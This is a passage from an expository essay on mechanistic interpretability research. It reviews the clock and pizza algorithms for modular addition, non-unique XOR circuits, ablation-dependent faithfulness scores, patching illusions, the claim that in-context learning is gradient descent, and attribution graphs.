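No wrong answer scores above 1. With 113 numbers, any single circle would give some wrong answers 99.8% of the right answer's score. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on five circles.

The formula is precise enough to replace parts of the network. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each circle, explained 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real scores with this weighted sum, the loss on new examples fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. They also broke the scores down into 12,769 waves and deleted all but 40, which cut the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten directions in the network's activity that carry the cosines and sines of the sum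 of the two inputs, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than guessing at random. A false description would almost certainly have failed these tests, because deleting nearly everything outside the description would have ruined the network's answers.

### The pizza algorithm

That evidence does not show that other networks add in the same way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add numbers modulo 59. A standard Transformer used the clock algorithm. A version with constant attention, which gives every token equal weight, also arranged the numbers in circles but used the circles differently. The researchers called this method the pizza algorithm.

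The pizza algorithm uses the point halfway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, 0 + 1 and 10 + 3 both give 1, and their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can work out the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint. With w for the angle between consecutive numbers, the scores are:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

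pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The farther apart the two numbers are on the circle, the more the extra factor lowers the pizza algorithm's score for the right answer. For 0 + 1 and 10 + 3, the clock algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1, while the pizza algorithm gives it 0.97 and 0.26. For 10 + 4, the midpoint is the centre of the circle, so every answer scores zero and the network needs another circle to identify the right one.

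Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. When they kept only one circle in the network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula explained 75%. The network's accuracy also fell to zero for certain differences between the two inputs, as expected if it used the pizza algorithm. Someone who looked only at the circles would have concluded that both networks used the clock algorithm.

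Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these two extremes. Networks with stronger attention tended to use the clock algorithm, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched to it. Many networks used neither algorithm. By a strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. The clock algorithm is a good explanation of the networks Nanda and colleagues studied, but not of how neural networks in general learn to add.

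Later work has looked for what these solutions have in common. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier studies found far fewer frequencies, or kinds of circle, in one-layer Transformers than in one-layer networks without attention. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the formation of circles in two-layer networks that start from random weights to a "lottery ticket mechanism". If that is right, the lottery ticket idea may explain more in these small networks than it has in large image classifiers.

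### Many circuits for one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria identify only one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this in many ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or checking for each input whether it is 1 while the other is 0.

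The network was small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit. They found 85 that gave perfect answers by themselves, and could interpret each one as a sequence of logical steps in about 536 ways on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for units that matched the intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing a step in the algorithm and changing the corresponding units always had the same effect on the answer. Both algorithms passed, with 159 different matches in all. None of the many similar networks they tested had only one circuit interpretation, and larger networks usually had more.

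However, many unrelated circuits can solve XOR perfectly, because it has only four different inputs, apart from added noise, and two possible answers. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on up to four logical tasks at once, the number of explanations fell with each added task. Modular addition has 12,769 inputs and 113 possible answers, so it allows far fewer competing explanations, though it could still allow some. But the problem also occurs outside XOR. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

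An engineer who wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation, because any explanation that makes this possible is enough. But someone who claims to have found the mechanism that the model uses has to rule out the alternatives, and these tests often can't.

Scores for individual components can be unreliable too. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that a component's measured effect varies widely from one input to another, even when researchers calculate it exactly. They recommend treating a circuit as a statistical estimate.

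### Scores that depend on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. The circuit had originally scored 87%. Wang and colleagues had described it as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead, which fits the hypothesis better, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores fell when they replaced activations with those from a single other sentence instead of an average, and some combinations of testing choices gave scores below zero.

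A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average across sentences before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's preferences on two sentences are 5 and 1, and the circuit's are 4 and 2. Averaging first gives a score of 3/3, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 80% and 200%, which average to 140%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave lower scores on their data. Their average also didn't show how widely scores varied between sentences. A few were in the tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model had almost no preference on those sentences.

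Some of this variation arises because different ablations measure different things, so two conflicting results can both be correct. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny Transformer built from a known program, in which one connection carries only the positions of the tokens. Setting that connection to zero destroys the positions, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. Replacing its activity with its activity on another input leaves the positions unchanged, so under that ablation the connection does not count. When Miller and colleagues judged three automatic search methods by the kind of ablation the methods themselves used, all three found the right circuit.

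Researchers could also reach opposite conclusions about internal covariate shift by measuring it differently. The problem is easier to fix for circuits, because every ablation has an exact definition and researchers only have to state which one they used. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. Other researchers have tried to standardize the tests. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) warns against judging a new circuit by its overlap with a known one, since circuits with similar overlap can differ in faithfulness. *MIB* (2025) compares methods on four tasks in five models.

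### When patching misleads

Researchers also patch single directions in a model's activations, to find where it stores a particular piece of information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can succeed in a place that the model doesn't use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

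h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected but always zero. For an input of 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). Patching them with the values for an input of 5, along the direction that combines the first two units equally, gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the output for an input of 5, although the third unit still has its old value. The patch produces it by turning a difference in the first unit into activity in the second, which is normally zero.

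Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2. They looked for a direction that records which of the two names comes first, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared when they patched in the opposite order. As a check, they repeated the patch without the part of the direction that has no connection to the output:

| Location of the patch | Preference removed | Without the disconnected part |
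|---|---|---|
| One direction in a layer of neurons | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Patching the whole layer of neurons slightly increased the preference rather than removing any of it, which is further evidence that the layer normally plays little part. The direction in the residual stream passed the check. Makelov and colleagues also showed that edits to a model's factual knowledge can work through dormant pathways. This would explain why earlier researchers could change a fact by editing layers that did not seem to store it. It also makes successful editing weaker evidence that an autoencoder's features are real.

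Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. The toy network gives the objection some support, since Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a different choice of axes for its three hidden units would make the misleading direction the genuine one. They reply that in GPT-2 such a change would have to mix activity from separate components, which is harder to justify. The dispute is partly about what an explanation is for, since a patch can control a model reliably without showing how the model normally works. Researchers who make claims about the normal mechanism have good reason to use the check in the table, which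 is easy to run.

### Is in-context learning gradient descent?

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), von Oswald and colleagues proposed that the model runs gradient descent internally as it reads the examples.

The idea is easy to follow for a linear model that starts with a weight of zero. After one step of gradient descent with learning rate η on N examples, its prediction for a new input x is:

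prediction = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

This is a sum of the known answers, each multiplied by the similarity between its input and the new one. A simplified attention layer can calculate this sum exactly. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a learning rate of 0.4 and a new input of 3, both methods give 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6, which continues the pattern of doubling. Von Oswald and colleagues found strong evidence that small Transformers trained on simple regression tasks learn this solution.

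Their title omits this restriction, and other researchers made similar claims about ordinary language models. The claim is disputed even for regression. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that Transformers learn a faster method, which uses curvature as well as slope.

Von Oswald and colleagues showed that some Transformer weights can carry out gradient descent on a given task. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) point out, in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, that this result had been confused with the claim that language models trained on ordinary text do the same, which does not follow. The small Transformers were trained on the same kind of task used to test them. The constructed solution also needs some weight matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros in a model the size of LLaMA-7B,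 and the real model's matrices are far less sparse.

Shen and colleagues also tested LLaMA-7B. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference. But when they put eight examples from a news classification task into the prompt in ten different orders, the model's predictions changed. Its in-context learning is therefore not equivalent to ordinary gradient descent on the batch. It could still be equivalent to a version that processes examples one at a time, or roughly resemble gradient descent. However, Shen and colleagues report that in-context learning and gradient descent also changed the model's output probabilities in different ways, and they call the equivalence an open hypothesis. As with the neural tangent kernel, people applied a sound result about a simplified case to practical models before anyone had checked that its conditions held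 there.

### Attribution graphs

Wang and colleagues worked out their circuit largely by hand, which would be impractical for every behaviour of a large model. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, from 2025, automates much of the work. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder, to imitate a model's layers of neurons using features that are easier to interpret. They substitute it for those layers to make a "replacement model". For a given prompt, they trace which features influence one another and the output, and draw these influences as an attribution graph. They applied the method to simple behaviours of an 18-layer language model.

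A graph of this kind describes the replacement model, so it explains the original only where the two work the same way. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the paper, the largest replacement model matched the original's top prediction on only 50% of prompts. The method also holds attention patterns fixed at their values in the original model, so the graph cannot explain why the model attends to one token instead of another. Choosing which token to attend to was the central step in the circuit for Mary and John. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

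The features also raise doubts, because the same prompt could produce different graphs if transcoders are as sensitive to the random seed as sparse autoencoders are. Tracing circuits through a model's own neurons would avoid this problem. Others can check the method, though. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, have replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs.

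### Harder tests of narrower claims

Nanda et al. and Wang et al. tested their proposed mechanisms in their original papers by removing or replacing the parts they considered important, whereas Ioffe and Szegedy left it to others to test their explanation of batch normalization. Wang et al. also searched for cases that would break their account, and published the ones they found. Such experiments are easier on a finished model because researchers can change one part and run it again at once, while testing a theory of training usually requires training new networks.

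Circuit claims are also much narrower. The flat-minima hypothesis was about neural networks in general, whereas the clock algorithm describes how certain small Transformers do modular addition, so part of the better record comes from claiming less. Researchers found that neither the clock algorithm nor the gradient-descent account of in-context learning applied reliably beyond the networks in which it was first found.

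A narrow account can still reveal something about training. Nanda and colleagues used the clock algorithm to track their network's learning by measuring how well it did with only the five circles it ended up using. This measure began to improve after about 1,400 epochs, roughly 8,000 epochs before the network's loss on new examples suddenly dropped. The network had been building the algorithm gradually, and the drop came as weight decay removed what it had memorized. But the researchers could define the measure only after working out the finished algorithm, which took a lot of manual work, and they could not use it to predict when the drop would come.
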